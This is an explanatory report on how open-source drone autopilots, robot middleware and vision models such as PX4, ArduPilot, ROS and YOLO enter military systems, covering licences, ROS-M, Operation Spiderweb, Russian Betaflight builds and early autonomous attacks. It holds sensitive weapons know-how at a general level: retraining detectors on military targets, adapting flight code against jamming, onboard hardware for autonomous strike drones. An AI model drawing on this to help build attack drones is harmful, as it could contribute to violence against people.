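# Military Use of Open-Source Robotics and Decision-Making AI: Risks, Licences and Release Rules

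## Open robotics and decision-making software, and what dual use means

Open-source robotics software is code for running drones, vehicles, robot arms and other machines that anyone may use, change and share. Farms, warehouses and universities rely on it. So do armed forces, arms makers and some armed groups, because the code that keeps a camera drone level in a gust of wind does the same for a drone carrying explosives. Related software chooses or recommends actions, and it can serve a delivery fleet or a military headquarters. The debate about the dangers of open release has mostly concerned large AI models. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Vincent Boulanin, who studies military AI at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argue in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) that robotics needs its own debate.

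### The layers of a crop-inspection drone

Suppose a farmer sends a small four-rotor drone over a wheat field to look for patches of disease. The flight depends first on sensing. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure the drone's motion, a barometer gives its height, a satellite receiver gives its position, and a camera looks down at the crop. No single reading is good enough to fly on. Gyroscopes react immediately, but their readings drift over time. Satellite fixes don't drift, but they arrive slowly and can be off by metres. A program called an estimator therefore combines the readings into a best guess of the drone's position, tilt and speed.

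The estimator is part of the autopilot, the software that stabilises and steers the vehicle. In PX4, a widely used open autopilot, a controller compares the drone's intended position with its estimated position and converts the difference into a desired tilt and thrust. A mixer then translates a command such as "turn right" into a separate command for each motor, based on where the motors sit on the frame. This cycle repeats many times a second. ArduPilot, an older open autopilot started by hobbyists, does the same job. Both can control more than one kind of machine. PX4, for example, uses the same codebase for aircraft, boats, ground rovers and submarines.

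Recognising a sick plant takes more computing power than flying does. PX4's documentation describes a common arrangement in which a second computer, the companion computer, processes the camera images while the flight controller flies the aircraft. The companion computer runs a vision model, typically a neural network trained on labelled photographs to mark objects in new images and give each a confidence score. The YOLO models from the company Ultralytics are a well-known open family. The same program can learn to find rusted leaves, sheep or trucks, depending on the photographs used to train it.

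Next, something has to choose what the drone does. Often this involves barely any AI. The farmer draws a route on a laptop, in a ground-station program such as QGroundControl, and the drone follows it. A more capable drone might drop lower by itself for a second look, or skip a corner of the field because the battery is running down. A programmer can write rules for this or use reinforcement learning, which trains the software by scoring the outcomes of its actions (for example, diseased area found minus battery used). The software adjusts so that actions leading to higher total scores become more likely. Stable-Baselines3 is a popular open library of reinforcement learning methods.

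A drone that learns by trial and error would crash many times, so the trials usually happen in a simulator. PX4 includes a layer that lets the real flight code run on a desktop computer and fly a simulated vehicle. Gazebo, an open robot simulator, can supply the simulated environment. FlightGear, an open flight simulator, serves a similar purpose for aircraft.

All these parts exchange data through middleware. The best-known example is the Robot Operating System, or ROS, now in its second generation. *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) describes a design in which each function runs as a separate "node". A camera node publishes images on a named channel, and any node that subscribes to the channel receives them. Parts are easy to swap because the publisher needs no information about the subscribers. A developer can replace the crop-disease model with a different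 one and leave the rest of the drone's software nearly untouched. Macenski and colleagues, most of whom worked at Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS, concede that a purpose-built program can run more efficiently on any single well-defined problem. They think the modular design is better in the long run because people can reuse and test its pieces. Technology also moves in both directions between civilian and military engineering, since ROS 2 sends its messages through an open communications standard that military systems, spacecraft and banks also use.

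| Layer | Open toolkit | Licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor drivers, position estimate, motor control | PX4 | BSD 3-Clause (permissive) |
| The same | ArduPilot | GPL version 3 (copyleft) |
| Middleware | ROS 2 | Apache 2.0 (permissive) |
| Object recognition | Ultralytics YOLO | AGPL version 3 (copyleft) |
| Choice of action, by reinforcement learning | Stable-Baselines3 | MIT (permissive) |
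| Simulation | Gazebo | Apache 2.0 (permissive) |
| Simulation | FlightGear | GPL version 2 (copyleft) |

Engineers call a system like the finished drone embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts through a physical machine. Decision-making AI is a wider term for software that selects an action or ranks options for a person, whether or not it controls a physical machine. The program that picks the drone's next move fits both terms, while one that advises the farmer which field to spray first is only decision-making AI.

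### What "open" means, and why roboticists publish

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may use, change and share for any purpose. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, even if the licence restricts their use. Meta released its Llama language models for download under terms that forbid some uses, including military ones, so they are open-weight but not open source.

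Licences come in three broad kinds. A permissive licence, such as PX4's, requires little beyond attribution. According to PX4's *Modular Architecture*, a company may change the code and sell it inside a closed product if it includes the copyright notice and the licence text. A copyleft licence, such as ArduPilot's, requires anyone who distributes the software, changed or not, to pass on the same freedoms. According to ArduPilot's *License (GPLv3)*, a manufacturer that sells drones running ArduPilot must tell customers that the software is open source and give them the code, but it does not need permission to use the software. It can also keep its own additions private by running them on a companion computer beside the autopilot. A use-restricted licence forbids named uses, such as military ones, so it is not open source under the standard definition maintained by the Open Source Initiative,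 which allows no discrimination between fields of activity. Some projects offer a choice of licence. Developers may take QGroundControl under either a permissive or a copyleft licence, partly because the project needs the permissive one to get into the phone app stores. A later section covers how far any of these licences can legally bind an army.

Roboticists have practical reasons for sharing their code. Few teams could write all the software a robot needs, and Macenski and colleagues credit packages contributed by ROS users with letting small teams build complex machines. They also see free code as the basis of mass adoption. ArduPilot's developers chose a copyleft licence to encourage cooperation. They believe that companies allowed to keep small improvements to themselves will do so, and that the project will then split into incompatible versions. The licence also lets owners keep updating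 a drone after its maker stops supporting it. Open code also lets researchers rerun another laboratory's experiment with the same code. Righetti and Boulanin want more caution about some releases, but in an essay for IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the engineers' association IEEE, they write that losing resources such as ROS and the code-sharing site GitHub would be devastating to the field.

### Two senses of dual use

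In arms control and export control, "dual use" usually describes technology with both civilian and military uses. Righetti and Boulanin trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which in the 1990s applied it to the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction. Writers on technology and society often use the term more broadly, for things made for a good or at least harmless purpose that can also be used in harmful ways their makers did not intend. Righetti and Boulanin adopt this broader sense, which covers burglary and stalking as well as war.

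Neither sense of "dual use" sorts robots very well. An open design for a surgical robot meets the narrow definition because an army surgeon could use it to operate on wounded soldiers, and the broad one because someone could use it to deliberately injure a patient. A library for coordinating swarms also meets both, since it could help ten drones share the work of surveying a farm or searching for enemy positions, and so does a flight controller. If all three are dual use, a laboratory can't tell from the label alone which of them to worry about.

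Righetti and Boulanin assess how likely misuse is and how much harm it could do. They rate drone flight-control software as riskier than an open surgical robot because people can misuse it more directly and the mobility it provides lets them do harm on a larger scale. They think swarming research also offers malicious actors more than surgical robotics does. But the risk also depends heavily on the form in which the work is released. A theoretical paper on swarms may leave a would-be user with years of engineering, while a tested and documented library leaves much less. Misuse-readiness describes how little extra work a released item needs before it can serve a harmful purpose. By that measure, an obscure swarm algorithm may matter less than a mature autopilot with no apparent connection to weapons. These rankings are expert judgement and are not based on a count of incidents. Righetti and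 Boulanin call for robotics bodies to start recording real cases, so that the field can learn which technologies people misuse, where, and for what.

### Military use, unlawful use and misuse

People discussing dual use often fail to distinguish between military use, unlawful use and misuse. Military use is any use by armed forces, including clearing mines or carrying supplies. Unlawful use is use that breaks the law, whoever does it. Misuse is harmful use that the makers did not intend. People disagree about what counts as misuse, because some may see a use as harmful while others consider it legitimate defence.

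Military use and misuse overlap, but they are not the same. When an army uses an open autopilot to deliver blood to a field hospital, that is military use, but hardly anyone would call it misuse. If a gang uses the same software to drop a grenade on a rival's house, that is criminal misuse with no army involved. Ukraine's drone makers use open flight software in attack drones to resist an invasion. Many people regard that as lawful self-defence, but a developer who wrote the code for hobby flying may still feel it has been misused. Even careful writers can apply the distinction inconsistently. Righetti and Boulanin write that military use is not necessarily misuse, but elsewhere in the same article they list military operations beside terrorism and crime as harmful purposes for which people may misuse open robotics.

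Whether an attack is lawful can depend on facts that no software developer could foresee. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, permits attacks on military objectives and protects civilian objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus, which can be a military objective while it carries soldiers but is protected again once it returns to purely civilian service. A drone might therefore strike the bus lawfully in the morning but, running the same code, strike it unlawfully that afternoon because the bus has returned to civilian use.

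### Autonomous weapons, piloted drones and advisory software

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Most armed drones that fly on open autopilots don't fit this definition because they are remotely piloted. A person watches the video, picks the target and steers or orders the attack, while the autopilot holds the aircraft steady. Advisory software might sort surveillance images or propose targets, and a commander then decides what to do. Remotely piloted drones and advisory software can both be highly automated and can both contribute to unlawful killing, but a person still decides whether to attack.

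On 4 September 2026, a United Nations expert group adopted a report that characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Nearly 130 countries were behind the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Because it refers to loss of life, this description is narrower than the general definition, which would also cover a machine that destroys only empty vehicles.

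Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends largely on what counts as a human choice of target. In a United Nations transcript, the group's chair distinguishes targets that the people planning an attack have picked themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, from a category of targets within which the machine determines what to engage. A weapon that chooses within a category still fits the characterisation of an autonomous weapon. On this reading, a drone remains an autonomous weapon when a person tells it to attack any tank it finds in a valley.

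The boundary with advisory software is less settled. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft by the same expert group, required the weapon and the other components to be "functionally integrated". The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the new phrase, "operating together", covers more. In a modern network, one sensor may spot an object, a separate program may analyse the data, and whichever weapon is nearest may fire. Sari writes that the wording, read literally, could make the sensor and the program parts of an autonomous weapon simply because they can feed one information, and that states might then have to review them as weapons under international law. The group's chair maintains that the new wording means the same as the old.

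If Sari is right, an army could make a general-purpose vision or analysis program part of a weapon system by how it connects the program, without changing the code. The text is not currently binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported from Geneva that in November 2026 states failed to open treaty negotiations and agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status they left unsettled.

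## How robot middleware and drone autopilots enter military systems

An army can download an open-source autopilot without buying it or asking permission. Making it usable by soldiers then takes roughly five steps: obtaining the code, adapting it, integrating it with hardware, testing the result, and keeping it working as parts, enemies and the code change. Open release makes all five easier, though not equally, and does little for several other things an armed drone needs.

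### From repository to fielded system

The code is free, so a maker of attack drones saves the time it would need to write and debug its own flight controller. The Linux Foundation's *Autopilot & Flight Control Software*, a page of statistics on open projects, puts the value of PX4's code at $622 million and counts 9,910 contributors. The drone maker saves less than that amount, because the code also covers submarines, rovers and many circuit boards that it will never use.

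Small changes to the code take little work, and integration becomes easier too. The PX4 autopilot runs on more than 110 boards from over 40 manufacturers, according to the *2025 Annual Report* of the Dronecode Foundation, which looks after PX4 and QGroundControl. In the same report, UVify, a company that makes swarming drones, says PX4 takes it from an idea to a working prototype in weeks, sometimes days. This is a testimonial from a paying member, but it fits what the software does, since PX4 gives UVify stable flight on the first day and lets it spend its time on the swarm.

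Open-source testing and maintenance meet only part of a military user's needs. Before PX4's version 1.16 came out, a Dronecode team made more than 85 test flights and found faults, including some in precision landing. Those flights benefit everyone who downloads the software, but they can't show a military user how its own aircraft will behave with a warhead on board and an enemy jamming its signals. Dronecode's projects also took in almost 18,000 code changes in 2025, which users get free, but anyone who has altered their own copy has to fit each new release around the alterations.

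Military users also need things that don't come with the code, such as explosive payloads and factories. The Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*, a Ukrainian study that polled 30 arms manufacturers, found that the hobby-grade Chinese autopilot boards used early in the war often failed under combat loads. Ukrainian startups were making tougher boards by 2024, but much of what they call their own production consists of assembling boards and loading firmware, and the critical components still come from abroad. The Ukrainian military news outlet Militarnyi puts the domestic share of production at 85% for frames but no more than 25% for flight electronics, motors and thermal cameras. *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes China tightening its controls on exports to Ukraine while more drone components flow to Russia. China can restrict the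 supply of motors and sensors this way, but not the supply of code that is already published.

Pilots also need training, especially for first-person-view (FPV) drones, small racing-type machines that they fly using video goggles and that take more skill than camera drones. CSIS, an American think tank, reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that private drone schools have been among the most important aids to getting unmanned systems into use in Russia. The schools add new equipment to their courses faster than state training centres do, and they pass pilots' complaints back to engineers.

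The KSE Institute (2025), a research group at the Kyiv School of Economics, reports that Ukrainian firms built their jam-resistant radio links partly on open-source platforms and partly on military-grade equipment. The open-source code gave them a starting point, but its developers had written it for peacetime radio conditions. The firms had to adapt it to jamming themselves, and repeat that work whenever Russian jamming changed.

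### What makes a release ready for misuse

Righetti and Boulanin trace misuse-readiness, or how little work remains after the download, mainly to the maturity of the work and the form in which its makers release it. The form of release covers who can get the work and what they need to know to use it. The same algorithm may appear in a paywalled paper, a compiled library that exposes only a few functions or a full public repository, but the access and knowledge needed to use it differ greatly. Righetti and Boulanin note that even experts can fail to use badly documented code.

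Drone autopilots are both mature and easy to get. ArduPilot had been in development for about 18 years by 2025, and anyone can download it with manuals and a ground-station program. ROS is also mature, public and well documented, but it is much further from being a weapon. It mostly carries messages between programs that somebody else has to write, so most of the engineering remains to be done. How ready software is for misuse also depends on the user. A Ukrainian electronics firm can use an open autopilot with little extra work, but someone who has never built a drone would find it much easier to use a finished one from a shop, which usually runs closed software.

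### ROS-M, the US military branch of ROS

The best-documented case is ROS-M (short for ROS-Military), which the US Army has described in its own publications. It is a collection of software for military robots that builds on the open ROS. The US Army's *GVSC Releases Open Source Robot Data Recording Tool* (2020) describes a "trusted community" of government and industry developers who share ROS-compatible packages suited to military use. *ROS-Military* (Towler and Bries, 2018) set out a plan for a central registry of defence components, so that each new robot programme could start from the work of earlier ones.

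Companies contribute to the registry. In 2021 the contractor Neya Systems added a program that plans routes across rough ground (Helfrich, 2021, *Off-road software suite to enable autonomous Robotic Combat Vehicles*). Civilians can also use some of the work, such as the recording tool that the Army released to the whole ROS community in 2020.

The Army built the Robotic Technology Kernel (RTK), a government-owned package of driving software, on top of ROS-M. The U.S. Army's *Annually released, government-owned autonomous software plays key role in student competition* confirms that RTK is based on ROS-M and describes university teams using it to steer small vehicles between chalk lines. RTK also drives Army supply trucks that follow a lead vehicle with a human crew. According to the military news site MilitarySpot, a version from the truck work went to the Marine Corps for ROGUE Fires, the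 vehicle in its developmental anti-ship missile system. Civilian middleware thus reached a missile carrier by way of ROS-M, RTK and the supply trucks, with an ordinary engineering reason for each stage. Because the supply-truck programmes are about driving in convoy, this history connects ROS with moving the launcher, not with choosing its targets.

ROS-M also shows that free code can still carry maintenance costs for an army. The trade site Robotics 24/7's *DoD Chooses Stratom for Stage II* describes a programme that got the benefits of open-source development while keeping "tight control" over the code. But the Pentagon did not control how long the ROS project would support the underlying software. ROS-M was built on the first generation of ROS, and the project had set 2025 as the end of support for that generation's last version. In 2021, the Pentagon therefore hired a team that included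 the robotics company Stratom to move RTK's modules to ROS 2 (Robotics and Automation News, 2021).

Many civilian contributors seem to have known little of this. In the ROS community forum thread *We need to talk about ROSM, RTK, WMI, GVSC, Weaponization*, a critic told fellow developers that they had become part of a supply chain for armed robots. One person who replied had only learned of ROS-M that day.

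### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bomber bases with more than 100 small drones. Agents had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins. Hired drivers then trucked the cabins close to the airfields. The attack reached targets as far away as eastern Siberia.

The drones in Ukraine's attack on Russia flew on ArduPilot, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. The evidence is mostly visual, and Rudra's *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia* draws the same conclusion from videos of the operation. ArduPilot's founders also publicly recognised their work. Chris Anderson, one of the three, commented under the footage that he had launched the project from his basement 18 years earlier, and his co-founder Jason Short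 wrote that he had "just wanted to make flying robots".

The damage is disputed. The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare* (Hamill, 2025) reports US estimates of about half that, with around 20 hit and 10 destroyed. An early account in Lawfare, a US publication on security law, noted that independent assessments had so far identified only about a dozen targets. Some of the gap comes from counting different things. An aircraft with a damaged wing counts as hit but not as destroyed, and light damage may not show up in a satellite photograph. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap between 41 and 20, since both figures are for aircraft hit. Even the lowest count is a serious loss, because Russia no longer makes these bombers.

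ArduPilot handled the drones' stability and navigation. People flew them remotely over Russia's mobile phone network, with target-recognition software (covered in the next section) as a backup. The SBU also needed agents inside Russia, a warehouse, trucks, explosives and good intelligence about where the bombers were, and the planning took 18 months. The autopilot was probably the easiest of these to get and to replace, since PX4 or Betaflight could have done a similar job. The attack is strong evidence that open flight code is good enough for a major military operation, but much weaker evidence that the code made the operation possible.

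Amanda Brock, who heads the British open-source association OpenUK, told Hamill that Russia could equally use ArduPilot and that the open-source community leaves judgements about use to lawmakers.

### Betaflight on both sides of the front

Spiderweb drew more attention, but Betaflight is probably used far more in daily fighting. It is open flight-control software for racing drones, and Righetti and Boulanin report that Ukrainian makers of one-way attack drones use it widely. In the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *How software modifications affects drone warfare*, a master sergeant in the Swedish armed forces writes that an overwhelming majority of the drones on both sides rely on open software such as Betaflight and a companion program for the radio link. This is a specialist's judgement, as he gives no count.

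His account of the Russian side is the most detailed evidence of how volunteers adapt open flight code for war. A group that began by collecting donations for Russian units started publishing its own version of the radio software in 2024. It later released a version of Betaflight called "Totalitarian Betaflight", which it updated as recently as December 2025. Its programmers mainly wanted to keep drones flying through Ukrainian interference. They released updates every two to four weeks and knew which version worked best in which area, so they were evidently hearing from pilots at the front. He knows of at least 25 such Russian builds, though developers regularly updated only about four of them during 2025.

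The volunteers started with an existing, working flight controller and spent their effort on the small part that kept failing in the war. They also skipped the slow testing that a civilian project does. As a result, some people were hurt by a change that helped drones survive interference but made them more dangerous to handle.

The Russian state's use of open-source autopilots is harder to trace. CSIS describes a pattern of civilian engineers and volunteers experimenting in garages, after which the government pays to standardise and mass-produce the designs that work in combat. Its example is the Molniya, a cheap strike drone. The Ukrainian research group StateWatch reports that experts who took captured Molniyas apart found mostly Chinese components, including flight controllers from a brand popular with hobbyists. Boards like these usually run open firmware, but this finding about hardware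 doesn't establish which software was on them.

In 2026, the Russian chipmaker NIIET and two partners announced that they had adapted ArduPilot to run on Russian-made microcontrollers, in place of the European ones that most flight controllers had used. They mention no military purpose, but they estimate demand at several million units a year, compared with the roughly 130,000 unmanned aircraft a year by 2030 forecast in the draft state strategy that CSIS describes. The two numbers may not cover the same kinds of drone. Still, demand for millions of flight controllers a year in Russia seems more likely to be military than civilian. If the project succeeds, it will also remove one of the few ways sanctions could affect a Russian drone's flight system, because they can stop shipments of European chips but the software is already in Russia.

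### PX4, Auterion and the Swiss dispute

PX4 grew out of work that Lorenz Meier began in 2008 at ETH Zurich, a public Swiss university. Meier later co-founded Auterion, which sells a commercial version of PX4 with hardware and extra software. The Swiss broadcaster RTS reported that the Israeli army used PX4 and that the software had turned up in Ukrainian drones. This was awkward in Switzerland because Swiss law bans the export of Swiss-made weapons to war zones.

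Swissinfo's *Swiss-designed software steers kamikaze drones* reports that ETH called the military use regrettable but said it had no legal recourse, since drone makers may adapt the open code just as phone makers adapt Android. Auterion acknowledged that people use the software in conflicts and said the same is true of every dual-use technology. The Swiss economic affairs office, SECO, thought at first glance that open-source control tools fell outside the export rules, but added that software usable in war was on the list of goods whose export the government had banned after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Swissinfo called this a legal grey area. The Israeli missile-defence expert Uzi Rubin told RTS that anyone, including a criminal organisation, could build a weapon with the software.

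Auterion has since become openly a defence company. In July 2025 it announced 33,000 "strike kits" for Ukraine, backed by a $50 million Pentagon contract (Auterion, 2025). A year later it began delivering 50,000 Shrike attack drones, made by the Ukrainian firm Skyfall, fitted with Auterion's kits and paid for by an unnamed European NATO country (Auterion, 2026). Auterion says its joint venture with Airlogix, another Ukrainian drone maker, has won a German contract for thousands more strike systems. The evidence for these deals comes from the seller's own announcements, which are reliable on who bought what but less so on how well the systems work.

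If the Pentagon contract covered only the kits, each cost about $1,500. The journalist David Hambling, writing in CTC Sentinel (2025), a counterterrorism journal published at the US military academy West Point, puts the cost of a typical FPV drone at under $500. So the customer pays perhaps three times the price of a whole basic drone for the hardware, guidance and support that Auterion adds to a free autopilot. The kits go to a small part of the fleet, since 50,000 drones is about 1% of the 4.5 million FPV drones that Ukraine aimed to buy in 2025.

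Arms companies also contribute money and code to the open-source projects they use. Auterion made 39% of all contributions to PX4 in 2025, and Meier chairs the Dronecode board. Firestorm, an American company with more than $100 million in Air Force contracts, runs PX4 on its military drones and joined the Dronecode Foundation in 2025. Dronecode is pleased that Auterion's work benefits every user, "customer or not". Those users include crop-spraying firms and university laboratories but also, unavoidably, any Russian engineer who downloads the code.

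### Islamic State and other armed groups

The evidence on armed groups is thinner. Righetti and Boulanin write that Islamic State and similar groups have used commercial drones and open software "like QGround" (presumably QGroundControl) for attacks in the Middle East for almost a decade. They rely on think-tank reports from 2017 and 2022 and don't describe any specific attack in which the software mattered. According to Swissinfo, the United States has warned its partners in the region that Islamic State could equip drones with PX4.

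Hambling recounts that Islamic State flew consumer quadcopters and hobbyists' fixed-wing aircraft carrying explosives in Iraq. They caused alarm and delayed operations but did little serious damage, and American jamming largely countered them. He thinks the danger has grown since then because the war in Ukraine has spread better equipment and the knowledge of how to use it. He considers something like Spiderweb "highly ambitious" for such a group because, although the individual elements are easy to obtain, it would also take organisation, which open-source repositories don't supply. In his view, a smaller attack would take much less effort.

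Many of the drones that armed groups and lone attackers fly run closed software. In 2019 an American used an ordinary drone from the Chinese company DJI to drop home-made bombs on his former girlfriend's house. He didn't need an open autopilot because the drone came with DJI's own. Closed software doesn't stop armies from using commercial drones either. Developers of a Russian replacement firmware for DJI drones claim to have installed it on about 200,000 of them, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. Being closed did make that system vulnerable, because the firmware was installed through special terminals, and a cyberattack on those terminals threatened to stop further installations.

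### Who depends most on the open layer

Large states depend least on open-source robotics software. The United States uses ROS and PX4 to save time and to keep contractors from building incompatible systems. Without them, the Pentagon could have paid for substitutes, as it had for decades, but these would have come later and cost more.

Small firms and volunteer workshops depend most on free flight code. The Wild Hornets, a Ukrainian charity that makes FPV drones, cut the cost of each drone from $400 to $350 as production grew, according to Militarnyi's *In Ukraine flight controllers for drones have been developed*. They make their own flight-controller boards, but a drone at that price leaves little money for a software licence, let alone a team to write an autopilot from scratch. Russia's volunteer programmers are in the same position. This complicates the ranking of states, because both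 Ukraine and Russia get much of their drone force from such small producers, and a government with money for missiles may still rely heavily on free flight code through its suppliers.

Armed groups' reliance on open-source software is the hardest to assess. Groups that fly finished consumer drones barely need it. A group that tried to build its own longer-range aircraft would need it badly, because it could not write its own autopilot or easily commission one. Hambling believes that well-supported groups could already assemble such aircraft. Open-source software matters more for what armed groups might try next than for what they have done so far.

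If the projects closed tomorrow, all of these users would still have the code, because copies are everywhere, but they would lose future fixes, test flights and support for new hardware. The Pentagon could hire a contractor to do that work, and Russian volunteers already maintain their own versions. A workshop that depends on other people's updates would have the most trouble, whether it makes attack drones or crop sprayers.

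## Vision and robot-control models aboard armed machines

An autopilot can fly a drone to a point on a map, but distinguishing a tank from a tractor there takes a vision model. Vision models have changed the fighting in Ukraine more than any other kind of AI aboard drones. The most useful ones are small and fairly old. The larger robot-control models that get most of the attention in civilian robotics have so far played no visible part in the fighting.

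### Retraining a general detector

An object detector such as YOLO draws labelled boxes around objects in an image. Its early layers respond to edges and textures, and its later layers to larger patterns such as wheels or leaves. Developers usually train it first on a large collection of everyday photographs. To add a new category, such as armoured vehicles, they train it further on labelled pictures of the new object, adjusting its parameters to reduce errors in its boxes and categories. This second round needs far fewer pictures than the first because much of what the network learned about edges and shapes carries over.

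Bychkov, Merkulova and colleagues at Kyiv's main university looked for software to find military objects in drone video. In *Exploring Neural Network Methods for Software of Military Object Detection*, they compared three general-purpose detectors, Faster R-CNN, SSD and YOLO, rather than designing a new one.

Suitable training images are harder to get than a detection model. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes a group of volunteers, later the defence ministry's Avengers team, who began in 2022 by labelling footage from roadside cameras. Their models learned to spot Russian vehicles on highways. After the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine and vehicles stopped moving freely along the roads, the footage and the models lost much of their value. The team had to start again with drone video, in which the same tank appears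 at different sizes and from different angles.

Ukraine wrote common rules for labelling and built a large military dataset. It also set aside a test set with tanks in different colours, tanks hidden in bushes and tanks under anti-drone nets. Approved companies can train their models on selected parts of the main dataset inside a protected system, without taking the data away. The labelled battlefield footage is therefore guarded much more closely than the detectors, which are free to download.

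A developer can do without the protected data, with some loss of accuracy. The Ukrainian company ZIR trained its target-recognition software on publicly available images. The software distinguishes infantry, trucks, tanks and artillery, as well as civilian cars and minivans. ZIR sells it on a module about the size of a bar of soap, and is using the open-source autopilot ArduPilot to develop drones that find and attack targets by themselves. CSIS reports that fitting the module to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month, because each type needs manual adjustment.

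The method also works on sound. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, identifies incoming drones and missiles by their noise. Its team developed the recognition software with Respeecher, a startup that had made synthetic voices for Hollywood. When Russia introduces a new type of drone, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to retrain the software, and then updates every station remotely. Few people would call this military use of a civilian technique misuse, since its purpose is to warn of attacks.

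Civilian vision software can also reach the front without anyone publishing it. The American company Skydio developed object tracking for consumer drones that filmed athletes, and later adapted it for military reconnaissance. An operator of the Lancet, a Russian attack drone made by ZALA Aero, described an AI feature called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach. CSIS infers, mainly from the similar names, that Ira is the same software as IRRA, which ZALA made for monitoring energy infrastructure and spotting wildfires. If that is right, ZALA turned a civilian product into part of a weapon in-house.

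### Why small models matter

A drone could send its video to a large computer elsewhere, but jamming can cut the link. Running the model on board avoids this, but the onboard computer then competes with the battery and the payload for weight and power. Miller and Lohn (2023), in *Onboard AI*, pointed out that the best-known AI systems run in data centres with plentiful computing power and electricity, which drones and satellites don't have.

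The model must also work quickly. Video often arrives at 30 frames a second, so a model has to process each frame in about 33 milliseconds to keep up. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers about 70 centimetres in that time. If its model needed a full second, the drone would travel 20 metres before it could react.

Small detectors can meet these limits. The small version of YOLOv5, an open detector released in 2020, has about seven million parameters and takes up roughly 14 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. A language model with seven billion parameters takes up a thousand times as much. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers also prefer small models because several specialised ones, each trained for one kind of camera or footage, analysed drone video more accurately than a single comprehensive model. Developers can also retrain a small model quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage.

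The usual computer for this work is a Jetson, a compact module that the American chip company Nvidia sells for civilian drones and robots. The modules aboard the Russian drones described below cost a few hundred dollars each. Nvidia's *What Are the Best Platforms for Running Open-Source AI Models on Drones* recommends Jetson modules for running open-weight models that must identify targets and act without a cloud connection.

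### What Ukrainian developers gained

CSIS's 2025 Ukraine study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Engineers told its researchers that they increasingly built on open computer-vision frameworks and existing models. This made particular sense for expendable drones, because a maker who expects to lose every aircraft has little reason to pay for custom software if free software does the job nearly as well.

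According to the study, autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The term here mostly means software that completes the approach after a person has chosen the target. Units that had needed eight or nine drones for a target could often manage with one or two. Soldiers could learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

These figures are plausible but rough. CSIS summarises the improvement as three to four times, but its own ranges allow for 3.5 times (20% to 70%) to eight times (10% to 80%). The numbers come from interviews, some with companies that sell the technology, and not from a trial that flew both kinds of drone under the same conditions. "Success" is also fairly loose, since Ukrainian forces expected a hit within a reasonable radius and not on an exact point. The saving in drones fits the percentages, since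 a unit would need five to ten attempts per hit on average at a success rate of 10–20%, and fewer than two at 70–80%.

The jump in success rates also doesn't measure how much open-source software added, because the firms combined free frameworks with their own images, engineering and combat tests. They usually encrypted the result to stop Russia from copying it. The free frameworks mainly saved them time and money at the start.

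In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about one in 200 of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Russia later put a simpler form of the technology into mass production. CSIS reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a cheap strike drone first built in volunteers' garages, has basic homing software. The operator picks a target, and the software follows it even if the radio link fails. It tracks a moving, high-contrast patch of the image without identifying the object. In September 2025, Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s, compared with roughly 400 of the much more expensive Lancets.

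In all these cases a person still chose the target. CSIS found in its Ukraine study that fully autonomous weapons were not yet present on the battlefield. Even in a December 2024 assault near Kharkiv that used only ground robots and drones, with no infantry, people operated the machines remotely. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War expressed a similar view in the title of *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, but later events have made both assessments outdated.

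### The first autonomous attacks

The earliest reported case is a Ukrainian test in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area, described in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the heavily contested eastern town of Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024. Ten quadcopters took part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. After checking with piloted drones, the Ukrainians concluded that the quadcopters had killed "a couple of soldiers" and hit a truck.

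Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, gave this account at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy. He had a commercial interest in telling a dramatic story, but little in admitting to a test that many lawyers would question. Nobody has published video of the attacks themselves, and the deaths are inferred from what the later flights found. If his account is true, the people CSIS interviewed either didn't know about the test or didn't mention it.

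More physical evidence exists for the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates its first known combat use to February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. By mid-May, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who has inspected recovered V2Us, Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day. Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025) reported that, according to Ukraine's military intelligence service, the V2U could search for and select targets by itself and used a Jetson Orin module as its main processor. The drone also had a mobile-phone connection through which a person could fly it.

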